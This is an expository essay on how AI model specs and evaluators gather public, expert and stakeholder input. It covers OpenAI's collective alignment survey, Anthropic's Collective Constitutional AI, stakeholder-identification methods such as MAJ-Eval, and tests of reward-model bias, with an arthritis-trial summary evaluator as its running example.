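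OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments by hand, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed preferences that the automatic method missed, such as how participants would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, its product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal.

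OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), both second-hand accounts, agree on the main outcomes. OpenAI adopted a proposal to clarify its wording on political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording allows political content for a broad audience whatever its subject, including a particular politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, although many participants wanted it. It deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this, and it fitted what the company already intended, but OpenAI wanted to do more research and product work first.

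| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Who could take part | OpenAI |
| Which topics and prompts to ask about | OpenAI |
| Which four answers to offer | OpenAI, using its models |
| Which answer was better, and why | The participants |
| What the Spec implied for each prompt | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Which disagreements became proposals | OpenAI researchers and a reasoning model |
| Which proposals to adopt, refuse or defer | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

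The public made one of these seven choices, and it was an important one. Participants also had a little influence over what counted as relevant, because they could write their own criteria. But they had no say over the final text, because OpenAI did not take its proposals back to them.

The refusal is easy to defend, because a person who ranks four answers to one political request cannot see what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests. OpenAI makes this point about its own study, which asked about individual preferences and left out wider social effects. But the same point limits how much legitimacy the study can provide. Participants had no chance to hear the company's objection and reconsider, so the company had to decide for itself whether the objection was sound.

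The study changed the Spec. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits the collective alignment process with several improvements in the September 2025 version. The notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates cover topics including mental health, teenagers and false premises, but do not mention another round of public input. In March 2026, OpenAI still said it was investing in collective alignment.

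### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which is older and gave the public a larger part, since participants wrote the principles. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the company's tools could not track. The team screened out people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because earlier testers like them had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The screening is understandable, but it excluded people whom AI may affect without their noticing.

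Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements, if that many were available, before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had supplied 21 initial statements, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or impossible to achieve with this kind of training, which left 275.

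Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, with roughly 700 people in one and 400 in the other before data cleaning. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. It scores about 0.69, although 88% of all participants support it. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement gets in, even though the first is more popular. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reasonably describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but it gives some protection to the smaller of two large groups. It doesn't protect a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group.

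The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They had no better reference point and worried that a document of a very different length might disrupt the training. The length of Anthropic's constitution therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It left out statements that divided the groups, such as one that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. The method found what people agreed on but left the model to resolve the hardest trade-offs, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

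Anthropic then trained two small models that were identical except that one used the public's constitution and the other used the company's. They scored almost the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% for the public version and 72.4% for the company's) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. So public input did not make the model noticeably worse. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the team had no direct measure of that and trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles.

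Anthropic never replaced its own constitution with the public one, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for the Claude 3 models. This precedent is mildly encouraging for the arthritis evaluator because it suggests that asking outsiders can reveal something the developer had given too little weight. It also shows that a company may choose to keep little of the public's work.

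### Selection by lottery

Neither study used a public lottery to choose its participants, though many citizens' assemblies choose their members this way. In a *stratified* lottery, the organisers send invitations to randomly chosen addresses. People willing to serve reply with details such as age, sex and education. The organisers set a quota for each category, usually to match the population, and a computer randomly selects a panel of volunteers to fill the quotas.

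The draw prevents the organisers from choosing people they expect to agree with them. Panels also tend to include people who would never answer a public consultation. But volunteers don't all have the same chance of selection. Suppose 500 graduates and 100 people without degrees volunteer for 60 places, and the quotas give half the places to each group. A volunteer without a degree has a 30% chance of a place and a graduate has a 6% chance. The quotas correct for the fact that graduates are more likely to volunteer, but they can't correct for differences that nobody measured, and people who give up several weekends to discuss medical summaries are probably unusual in some of those ways.

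A random panel can miss small groups entirely. If 1% of adults have rheumatoid arthritis, the chance that a simple random panel of 60 includes none of them is 0.99^60, or about 55%. Even a survey of 1,000 people would include only about ten. The organisers can reserve seats for patients, but then somebody must decide which illnesses deserve seats, which raises the question of who should decide again, on a smaller scale.

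Selecting the members fairly does not give them power either. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had a judge as chair and 99 members of the public, whom a polling company recruited to reflect the population. The assembly recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed it in a referendum in 2018. Parliament had chosen the topics and was free to ignore the recommendations. The assembly mattered because politicians had agreed to consider its recommendations and the country could already decide the question by binding referendum. A developer that wanted similar authority for a panel would have to commit in advance, for example by agreeing to adopt any role that two-thirds of the panel supports.

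### Deployers, experts and affected communities

The organisation that deploys an evaluator or the model it trains usually knows the setting better than the developer does. A hospital group, for example, knows who reads the summaries and has to deal with the consequences for patients. OpenAI's Model Spec lets organisations that build on OpenAI's models change defaults such as tone, depth and point of view, but not override its hard rules on safety. A hospital could similarly add a fatigue criterion to a general-purpose evaluator, but it could just as easily remove one if the summaries made an expensive treatment look bad. Letting deployers add roles but not delete them would keep most of the benefit.

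Domain experts have the strongest claim where a question has a right answer. A panel of patients shouldn't vote on whether a summary reports a confidence interval correctly. OpenAI relied on mental health experts in October 2025 when it trained a version of GPT-5 to recognise signs of distress. Expertise is a weaker basis for deciding what matters, as rheumatologists' long neglect of fatigue suggests. The developer also picks the experts, and can pick ones likely to agree with it.

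It is hard even to say who the experts on moral questions are. AI executives have sought advice from leaders of various faiths, as PBS News reports in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). Anthropic met privately with dozens of religious scholars, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). The scholars signed nondisclosure agreements, and the company required key parts of many conversations to stay confidential. There may be good commercial reasons for this, but it leaves a believer with no easy way to find out whether anybody presented her tradition's view or whether Anthropic listened.

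Affected communities have a lot at stake and know things that others don't. The most relevant example is OMERACT, which sets the standard measures for arthritis trials. Patients got fatigue added to those measures by joining OMERACT instead of commenting from outside. But it is hard to decide who speaks for a community. The patients who attend conferences are likely to be healthier, better educated and more comfortable with researchers than most. Patient organisations can help because they can have their own members and elections, but they may also depend on money from drug makers.

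A representative public sample cannot replace these patients. If ten of the 1,000 participants in the Anthropic project had been arthritis patients, they could not have got a criterion on fatigue past the cut-off unless most of the other 990 also cared about it.

### The state

Of the candidates, only a government can bind every company at once, punish violations, and, in a democracy, be removed by voters. It can also use its powers to impose its own opinions.

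In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two requirements. The models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers government purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

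In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors show compliance largely through paperwork, such as acceptable-use policies and model descriptions, and they must give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. This is less intrusive than a government test of ideology would be, and it leaves companies considerable room to decide what neutrality requires.

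That room exists because "neutral" can be defined in different ways. The order's choice of DEI as its example of a dogma is itself a judgement about which views are partisan. In the Anthropic project, the statement that AI should not be trained on DEI principles failed because too few participants agreed with it. A developer can therefore get conflicting instructions from an elected government and a survey of the electorate. Neither result necessarily represents what the public wants, because the sample was small, the question was different, and a national election settles many issues at once.

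The order would affect the arthritis evaluator only if a federal buyer, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, wanted the model. Even then, it would rule out some kinds of bias but would not determine whether patients have a role. The state is better placed to set minimum requirements than to draw up the list. For example, it could require developers of medical evaluators to show that patients had taken part.

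### Consultation without power

Some critics would rather have a company decide openly than consult people it is free to ignore. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this argument in a 1969 article about public participation in city planning. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder and placed consultation in the middle, among the forms of tokenism, because people who are consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Consultation can even leave them worse off, because a developer that surveys patients and then drops fatigue from its list can still tell a regulator that it consulted patients.

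OpenAI partly anticipates this objection by listing legitimacy among the limits of its study, although its stated concern is that people may find the automated steps hard to interpret. Lawfare addresses power more directly when it asks whether outsiders who examine Claude's constitution will have any meaningful authority to amend it.

The critics are right that a survey doesn't give participants the authority to decide. But it seems too strong to say that a developer should ask people what they want only if it is prepared to obey them. OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content even though many participants wanted it, and that may well have protected people who weren't in the study. A patient panel could also be mistaken, for example by rewarding summaries that make a weak drug sound hopeful.

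A developer can also agree to consider advice without promising to follow it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a 2023 process with 1,000 Americans for which OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience". OpenAI promised to attend a roundtable with participants and to consider and respond to the findings, but not to adopt them. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* suggests a somewhat stronger duty for Anthropic, which would consult the constitution's lead author and the latest Claude Opus model about every change and announce publicly if it overrode either of them. Both advisers are Anthropic's own, but the same rule would work for an outside group such as a patient organisation.

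The arthritis developer could draft the list, because it has to build the evaluator and answer for it. Clinicians and statisticians would decide what counts as an accurate report of a trial. A patient organisation that the developer doesn't fund would decide which effects on daily life a summary has to cover. The developer could overrule the organisation only by publishing the decision and the reason. The developer would still choose the organisation, so patients outside it would need a way to object.

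## Drawing up the list of roles

Most procedures for finding roles start from a few obvious people and search for others. Bammer (2021), in *Stakeholder engagement primer*, advises researchers to make the first search wide and to include people who disagree with one another or hold unpopular views. The developer then has to cut the list to a number that the evaluator can handle. It's best to finish the search before cutting, because a developer who does both at once will probably drop the awkward roles first, and will leave no record of having considered them.

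### Tracing outwards from the obvious roles

Sharp, Finkelstein and Galal (1999), in *Stakeholder identification in the requirements engineering process*, complained that the literature offered examples and categories of stakeholders but no help in finding the stakeholders of a specific system. Their own procedure starts from four *baseline* groups: the system's users, its developers, the "legislators" who make rules that apply to it, and the decision-makers in the organisations that build and use it. The developer lists the specific roles in each group, then looks for three kinds of neighbour around every role:

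- suppliers, who give that role information or do supporting work for it
- clients, who use or inspect what that role produces
- satellites, who deal with that role in some other way

The developer then repeats the search around each new role.

For a rheumatologist who reads a summary of an arthritis drug trial, the suppliers include the researchers who ran the trial, and the clients include the patient who gets the prescription and the pharmacist who checks it. A professional society that publishes treatment guidelines is a satellite. If the developer starts again from the patient, they might find her husband, who notices that she is too tired to cook.

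The patient never sees a summary but gets onto the list in the first round because the doctor writes the prescription. This only works if the developer treats the prescription as something the doctor produces. A developer who thinks of the doctor only as a reader would find nobody to list beyond the doctor.

The list also grows quickly. If every role led to just three new ones, four baseline roles would become 52 after two rounds (4 + 12 + 36). Somebody has to decide when new roles are no longer relevant, which is another boundary judgement. Tracing also can't reach people who have no dealings with anyone on the list, such as a person with arthritis who has no doctor.

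Alexander describes the procedure as asking each person interviewed who else might be worth speaking to. He thinks it is sensible but may be slow, and will probably reveal only the stakeholders everybody already knows. That seems a fair criticism of the interviews but less so of the tracing, because a developer can follow a prescription to a pharmacist even if nobody has mentioned pharmacists.

### Working through a checklist

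Alexander prefers to start from a template. He draws the product in the middle of a diagram and puts three rings of people around it. Each ring has standard *slots* for the kinds of people a project will probably have. Some slots turn out to be empty. Nobody maintains a distress flare, for example, because a sailor fires it once and disposes of it. The advantage over a blank sheet of paper is that the developer has to consider each slot before deciding that it is empty.

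Some of his slots, applied to the arthritis summaries, might look like this.

| Ring | Slot | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| People who run the product | Normal operator | Doctor who requests and reads a summary |
| | Operational support | Librarian who trains doctors to use the system |
| People who depend on or pay for its results | Functional beneficiary | Patient whose doctor reads the summary |
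| | Interfacing system | Manager of the hospital's records system |
| | Purchaser | Hospital group |
| Everyone else with an interest | Regulator | Medicines regulator |
| | Financial beneficiary | The developer's investors |
| | Negative stakeholder | Patient group that opposes AI summaries |

Distance from the middle doesn't indicate importance. Alexander recalls how English Heritage, a body that protects historic buildings, stopped a railway signalling project the day before its launch because the work would have demolished an attractive Victorian viaduct. English Heritage didn't need to know or care about signals to do this, and a project team that interviewed only railway staff could easily have missed it.

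The slots leave out some patients whom a medical summary could harm. A functional beneficiary gains from the product's results, and a negative stakeholder opposes the product. A patient who takes the wrong drug because of a misleading summary fits neither slot, since the product harms her and she doesn't know enough to oppose it. Alexander calls his slots a bare minimum and allows for others, so a developer could add one for people whom the product might harm without their noticing.

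The list also depends on what the developer puts in the middle. If the evaluator is in the middle, the engineers who run it are the operators, the product team benefits from its scores, and doctors and patients are in the outermost ring. If the summariser is in the middle, doctors are the operators and patients are the beneficiaries. The summariser is the better choice because the evaluator affects patients only through the summaries it rewards.

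Some fields have their own checklists. *stakeholder identification criteria for muse* (2021), from Cochrane, an organisation best known for its systematic reviews of medical research, lists ten groups for health projects, including patients, providers, policy makers, product makers and peer-review editors. For each group, the team writes down what decisions its members make, how the matter affects them, and how many of them it can realistically engage on its budget. Patients are in the first row of the worksheet, so the team is unlikely to forget them. The checklist is less helpful for distinguishing between patients. Someone newly diagnosed and someone who has taken the drug for ten years fall into the same row, although they probably want different things from a summary.

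### Asking people to name others

Neither method draws much on what people in a field know about one another. In *StakeNet*, a method from Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010), the team asks the stakeholders it already knows to recommend other people and roles, then asks those people to do the same. The team treats the recommendations as links in a network of people and ranks each person by their position in it, for example by how many recommendations they receive.

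Lim and Finkelstein (2012), in *StakeRare*, extended the method from people to requirements. Stakeholders rate an initial list of requirements. Software then suggests further requirements to each stakeholder, based on what people with similar ratings wanted. The final ranking combines everyone's ratings, giving more weight to people with more influence in the network.

The researchers tested both methods on a system with 30,000 users that University College London was introducing for building access, library services and identity cards. For StakeNet, they surveyed and interviewed 68 stakeholders. The method found most of the stakeholders on the researchers' reference list. It also identified a critical role whose omission had done the project considerable harm. The StakeRare study involved 87 stakeholders and produced a more complete and more accurately ranked list of requirements than the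 project's own method had, in much less time.

These are good results, and the overlooked role shows what referral can add. But both tests used the same project, in one large organisation where most people have colleagues who can name them. The patient whose doctor reads the summary has no colleagues in the hospital group who could name them. Recall also measures success only against stakeholders whom somebody eventually identified.

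 Like the salience test, the ranking can favour people who are already well connected. Suppose seven people recommend the hospital's medical director, five recommend the lead rheumatologist, and a single nurse recommends a patient organisation. Counting recommendations puts the patient organisation last. If the team weights ratings in the same way, a criterion on fatigue that the organisation rates 5 out of 5, and the other two rate 1, gets an average of about 1.3 instead of the unweighted 2.3. (These numbers are invented.)

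The people the developer asks first also affect who ends up on the list. If they are all engineers and hospital managers, it may take several rounds to reach the nurse, and a developer in a hurry would stop before then. Including the nurse and the patient organisation from the start takes almost no extra effort.

### What reviews of these methods found

*A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation* (Pacheco and Garcia, 2012) started with about 980 references and kept 47. Of the 40 that dealt with methods, six only listed possible stakeholders, 23 examined how stakeholders interact with each other or with the system, and 11 assessed stakeholders, mostly by the priority of their interests.

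Pacheco and Garcia found no common framework, which makes it hard to choose among the methods. Well-known industry standards recognise different types of stakeholder but don't explain how to find every stakeholder. Several methods also don't explain how a team can tell when it has found enough people. Most of the studies had not validated their methods, so the reviewers couldn't tell what difference any of the methods made in practice.

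They also looked for evidence on what happens when a team misidentifies its stakeholders. A team that includes someone who isn't a stakeholder will probably write requirements that meet no real need, while overlooking a stakeholder will leave requirements out and may make the specification inconsistent. These claims are plausible, but they rest mainly on the definition of a good specification. Only two of the 47 sources addressed the question, and these appear to be international standards for software quality, not studies of actual projects.

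A later review suggests that the field remained fragmented. Lewellen (2021), in *A comprehensive approach to identifying key stakeholders in complicated software ecosystems*, found 15 processes for identifying stakeholders. Most focus on one task, such as finding influential people, filling notable roles, or reaching new people through known ones, and only one covers all three. Lewellen studies groups of companies that build on a shared software platform, and thinks that finding every stakeholder is often impossible, so the aim is to find the "key" ones. In early interviews, practitioners tended to say that these were the people with the largest financial impact or deep technical knowledge, a standard that almost no patient would meet.

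### Extracting roles from documents

A language model can produce a list of roles in seconds. The most developed system that does this for AI evaluators is MAJ-Eval, which builds personas from texts in the relevant field. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed it, in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, because researchers usually invent personas by hand. One study's "teacher" might focus on grammar and another's on keeping pupils engaged, so the results are hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues presented the system at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology.

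MAJ-Eval works in five steps:

1. Researchers choose documents about the task, preferably papers that report interviews with the people involved.
2. A language model reads each document and lists the stakeholders in it. For each one, it records a description, what that stakeholder wants from the outputs, and the evidence for this in the text. Chen and colleagues call each such want an evaluative *dimension*.
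3. The model merges similar stakeholders into groups and removes duplicate dimensions. It then writes one persona for each remaining dimension, with a name, a background, a specialty, psychological traits and social relationships.
4. Each persona scores the output separately. The personas within a group then debate and may revise their scores, while a coordinating model picks who speaks next.
5. Another model summarises the feedback and averages the final scores.

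The personas can be very specific. One persona for a task on children's stories is Emily Thompson, a curious four-year-old from Seattle who attends preschool. Whether children belong on the list is a separate question from whether a language model can judge as a four-year-old would.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 70 question-and-answer pairs for children's storybooks and 102 AI-written summaries of medical research, all of which human experts had already rated. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlations for overall quality with two underlying models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

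| Evaluator | Stories, Claude | Stories, Qwen | Medical, Claude | Medical, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge with no role (G-Eval) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| A "general public" and a "critic" (ChatEval) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Stakeholders with one-line roles | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| MAJ-Eval | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

MAJ-Eval comes first in every column. The one-line roles were prompts such as "You are a preschool teacher who often reads books to your students." Replacing them with detailed personas helped a lot on the medical summaries but hardly at all on the stories. One-line roles did slightly worse than a single judge with no role on the medical summaries when the model was Claude.

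MAJ-Eval's lead on medical summaries, a correlation of 0.39 against 0.34, could easily be chance, because with 102 summaries the 95% confidence interval around 0.39 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.55. MAJ-Eval also did worse than simpler methods on some individual criteria. It scored 0.21 on whether a summary matched the reference in its patients, treatment and outcomes, while a single GPT-4 judge scored 0.31.

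In one example, MAJ-Eval's medical researcher personas caught an omission that the single judge appears to have missed. An AI-written summary on oxygen therapy for lung disease did not distinguish patients whose blood oxygen drops from those whose blood oxygen does not. The personas and human experts both gave it 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the single judge gave it 1.00. One persona, Dr. Lukas Wagner, also objected that the summary's repetitive wording might confuse AI tools, which probably matters little to most readers.

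The debates brought 15 of the 20 stakeholder groups closer to the human ratings. Members of all 11 Claude groups agreed with each other more after debating, but members of eight of the nine Qwen groups agreed less.

### Two models, two lists

The appendix to the paper gives the groups that each model drew from the same two medical papers.

| Qwen3-235B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | Clinicians |
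| Medical researchers | Medical researchers |
| Evidence synthesis researchers | Medical review experts |
| Clinical librarians | Emergency physicians |
| | Interdisciplinary clinicians |
| | Public health consumers |

Only two names appear on both lists. Evidence synthesis researchers and medical review experts are probably the same people, which would make three. Even so, switching the model changed about half the list, with the same documents and instructions. Chen and colleagues wanted a method that different teams could reproduce, but on this evidence the list of roles doesn't yet meet that aim.

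Neither list names patients. The closest role is "public health consumers", which might include some patients, but a person who looks up health information is not necessarily ill.

The choice of documents is one likely reason. One of the two papers is about clinicians' trust in AI decision support, and the other is about the uses and harms of language models in medical systematic reviews. Chen and colleagues chose them because they were recent and relevant, and because resources were limited. Interviews with patients about how they read trial results might have produced a very different list.

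The task description may also have shaped the lists. For the medical task, it says the summaries "are designed to help medical professionals", and the model has to extract perspectives relevant to that task. The model was therefore given medical professionals as the audience before it read either paper. The description of the story task mentions parents and children, and both models included them in their lists. This doesn't prove that the description caused the difference, because the story papers were also about families. A simple test would be to keep the medical papers and change only the stated audience.

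The correlations can't reveal the omission. Medical experts supplied the human ratings, which covered fluency, the match with the reference summary, the direction of the treatment's effect and the strength of the evidence. A patient role that cared about fatigue would disagree with those ratings and lower MAJ-Eval's score, even if it represented patients perfectly. Something similar happened in the story task, where the "language researchers" agreed less with the human ratings after their debate because they had started to consider things like richness of vocabulary, which the human raters had not scored. Chen and colleagues reasonably regard this as enrichment, but it lowers the system's score in the table.

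The comparison with one-line roles shows that a fuller description of a role can help, but it doesn't test whether the roles were the right ones, because both versions use roles from the same extraction process.

Cost is a poor reason to keep the list short. Chen and colleagues estimate that judging one item with two documents and four groups costs about $0.42, nearly half of which goes to building the personas, a one-time expense. At that rate, each extra group adds between five and six cents per summary. Over 100,000 summaries that comes to $5,000 to $6,000, far less than paying people to read them.

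### Asking a model for the people affected

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, skip the documents and ask a model directly. They gave GPT-4o a definition of "stakeholder" and a one-line description of a system, then asked for three high-stakes users, three kinds of people the system affects, and three kinds it affects at second hand. For an AI assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery, GPT-4o named:

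- surgeons, primary care physicians and radiologists
- patients who need surgery, patients with chronic conditions and patients with acute injuries
- family members, nurses and healthcare administrators

Patients take up a third of this list, probably largely because the prompt reserved places for affected people, as Alexander's template does. But it's also hard to think about surgery without thinking of patients, so the comparison with MAJ-Eval doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. A drawback of fixing the number of places is that the model must name three kinds of people in each category, whether there are two or ten.

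To judge risks, Yadav and colleagues then wrote a sentence for each role, such as "surgeons using" the assistant, and had a model produce six paraphrases of each. A risk-assessment tool from IBM, which also runs on a language model, listed the risks it inferred from each paraphrase. A risk counted for a role only if the tool listed it for every paraphrase that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict whenever at least two roles differed on whether something was a risk.

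| System | Roles | Risks | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Surgery assistant | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

In the surgery example, patients and family members had a higher share of risks than most other roles. Yadav and colleagues conclude that a stakeholder's role significantly influences how risky a system seems. They also built a tool that explains each conflict by comparing the reasons for and against, so a developer can see, for instance, that two roles disagree about whether human review is enough of a safeguard.

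However, the conflict rates are hard to interpret. Under the strict rule, a risk that comes up in five paraphrases out of six doesn't count, so two roles can "conflict" because of a small change in wording. The prompts also described doctors as "using" the assistant but patients as people it "impacts", and the word "impacts" alone might suggest more risks. No real patients or surgeons took part, which Yadav and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

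All three models in these two studies are now far behind the best available, and newer ones may well write fuller lists. But they would still work from whatever task description the developer gives them.

### A combined list for the arthritis summaries

Since the methods fail in different ways, it makes sense to combine them. The arthritis developer could first rewrite the task description to mention both the people who read the summaries and the people whose treatment may change because of them. It could then trace outwards from the baseline roles and check the result against Alexander's slots and Cochrane's ten groups. Next, it could ask people for referrals, starting with a nurse and a patient organisation as well as its own contacts. It would use language models last, so that their suggestions don't shape what people say, and would use more than one model and more than one set of documents.

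The result might look like the table below. The referral is invented, and GPT-4o's suggestions come from the surgery example.

| Role | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Prescribing doctor | Tracing (baseline user); Alexander's normal operator; both MAJ-Eval lists |
| Patient who reads the summary | Tracing (baseline user); Cochrane's patients |
| Patient whose doctor reads it | Tracing (client of the doctor); Alexander's functional beneficiary; GPT-4o |
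| Family carer | Tracing (second round); GPT-4o |
| Specialist nurse | GPT-4o |
| Pharmacist | Tracing (client of the doctor) |
| Trial researcher | Tracing (supplier to the doctor); both MAJ-Eval lists |
| Systematic reviewer | Both MAJ-Eval lists, under different names |
| Patient who needs an interpreter | Referral by the nurse |

The search also turned up several roles that the developer might decide not to include. The hospital group can already ask for what it wants through its contract. The developer can add a regulator's rules to the evaluator as fixed requirements, so nobody has to guess how a regulator would score a summary. Drug makers, who fall under Cochrane's "product makers", know a lot about their trials but have an obvious interest in flattering summaries, so the developer might ask them to correct errors but give them no part in the score. Clinical librarians could share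 a role with systematic reviewers if the two groups turn out to want the same things. The developer should keep all of these roles on the long list, with the reasons for not including them separately, because a patient organisation may disagree with some of those reasons.

Nine roles may still be too many. If the developer has to merge some, it would be safer to merge the trial researcher with the systematic reviewer than to merge the two patients who don't read the summaries themselves. The researcher and the reviewer both mainly want the summary to report the evidence fairly. Both patients need the doctor to have the right facts, but one also needs wording that keeps its meaning in translation.

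Several methods found the prescribing doctor, but only one found the pharmacist, and only the nurse thought of the patient who needs an interpreter. When individual methods keep finding roles that the others missed, more roles probably remain, and the overlap between methods can help estimate how many.

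## Which perspectives are left out, and why

An estimate of how many roles a search has missed doesn't identify them. But they are rarely a random selection, because each step in building an evaluator tends to lose particular people. The arthritis patient who needs an interpreter, for example, might be missing because the rating form was in English, which a translation would fix. A translation wouldn't help if nobody recruited her, or if the developer tried a judge that scored summaries as she would and then dropped it because its scores differed from the clinicians'.

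| Step | Who tends to be lost | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting raters | People who are ill, busy, offline or wary of surveys | The developer can't say who the raters were |
| Accepting languages | Speakers of other languages and of low-status dialects | Scores change when only the dialect changes |
| Reading the published literature | Groups that researchers seldom study | Studies claim to cover "people" without saying which people |
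| Paying for the work | People with no budget | Every criterion matches something the customer already measures |
| Choosing experts | People who know the illness by living with it | All the reference ratings come from one profession |
| Validating the judge | Raters with a minority reading | The AI judges agree with one another more than the human raters do |

None of these signs proves that a perspective has been left out. Judges sometimes agree because the right answer is obvious, and what a hospital measures may also be what its patients want.

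### Recruitment

The people who compare answers for reward models are typically crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Somebody with painful hands is unlikely to spend an afternoon clicking through summaries for a small fee. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that most datasets of these comparisons come with little documentation of their annotators, so outsiders can rarely check who did the work.

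Even when nobody recorded who the raters were, researchers can compare a reward model's scores with the opinions of known groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this for seven openly available reward models. The datasets it used included OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and the answers of 60 demographic groups, and PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people gave feedback on language models.

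Elle gave each reward model a question with each possible answer in turn, then converted the scores into probabilities:

P(answer c) = e^r(c) / (sum of e^r over all the possible answers)

The reward model's alignment with a group is the average, over all the questions, of

1 − (distance between the model's probabilities and the group's answers) / (largest possible distance)

A perfect match gives 1 and a complete mismatch gives 0. The answers in OpinionQA have an order, so the Wasserstein distance is used there, which depends on how many people would have to change their answer and by how many steps. PRISM's answers have no order, so Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares only how likely each answer is.

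Suppose a question has the answers "agree", "unsure" and "disagree", and a reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0. The formula turns these scores into 67%, 24% and 9%. If 20% of a group agree, 30% are unsure and 50% disagree, the distance is about 0.88 steps out of a possible 2, and the alignment is 0.56.

Overall alignment depended mainly on the choice of reward model. For PRISM's respondents as a whole, it ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia-7B. The order of the groups was more stable. When Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by how well each reward model matched them, the rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and did worse with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes. This pattern would be unexpected if reward models simply reflected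 the views of young, educated crowd workers.

The measure may explain part of the pattern. In the example above, a reward model that gave all three answers the same score would have an alignment of 0.85, much better than the model with a definite preference. Equal scores are close to the opinions of any group whose members disagree, and far from those of a group that is nearly unanimous. If several of the seven models score most answers about equally, their rankings of groups would tend to agree, and strongly partisan groups would rank low, even if no model had learned any group's views. Comparing these rankings with those from a model that scores every answer equally would show how much of the pattern the measure doesn't explain.

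Elle also tried to steer the reward models with prompts. One kind of prompt described a member of the target group, another told the model to answer as a member, and a third supplied a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and most of the models matched the target group better without a prompt. So a developer who finds that a reward model underrepresents patients' views probably can't fix it by adding "score this as a patient would". LLM judges may respond better to such prompts because developers build them to follow instructions.

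### Later tests of reward models

Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024, and the seven models were not new at the time. Researchers have since tested newer models, though on somewhat different questions.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and similar systems on pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Leading models tended to score the sentence that went against the stereotype higher for race and religion, and the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. These tendencies can cancel out, so a model can have an overall bias score near zero without being neutral on any of these four topics.

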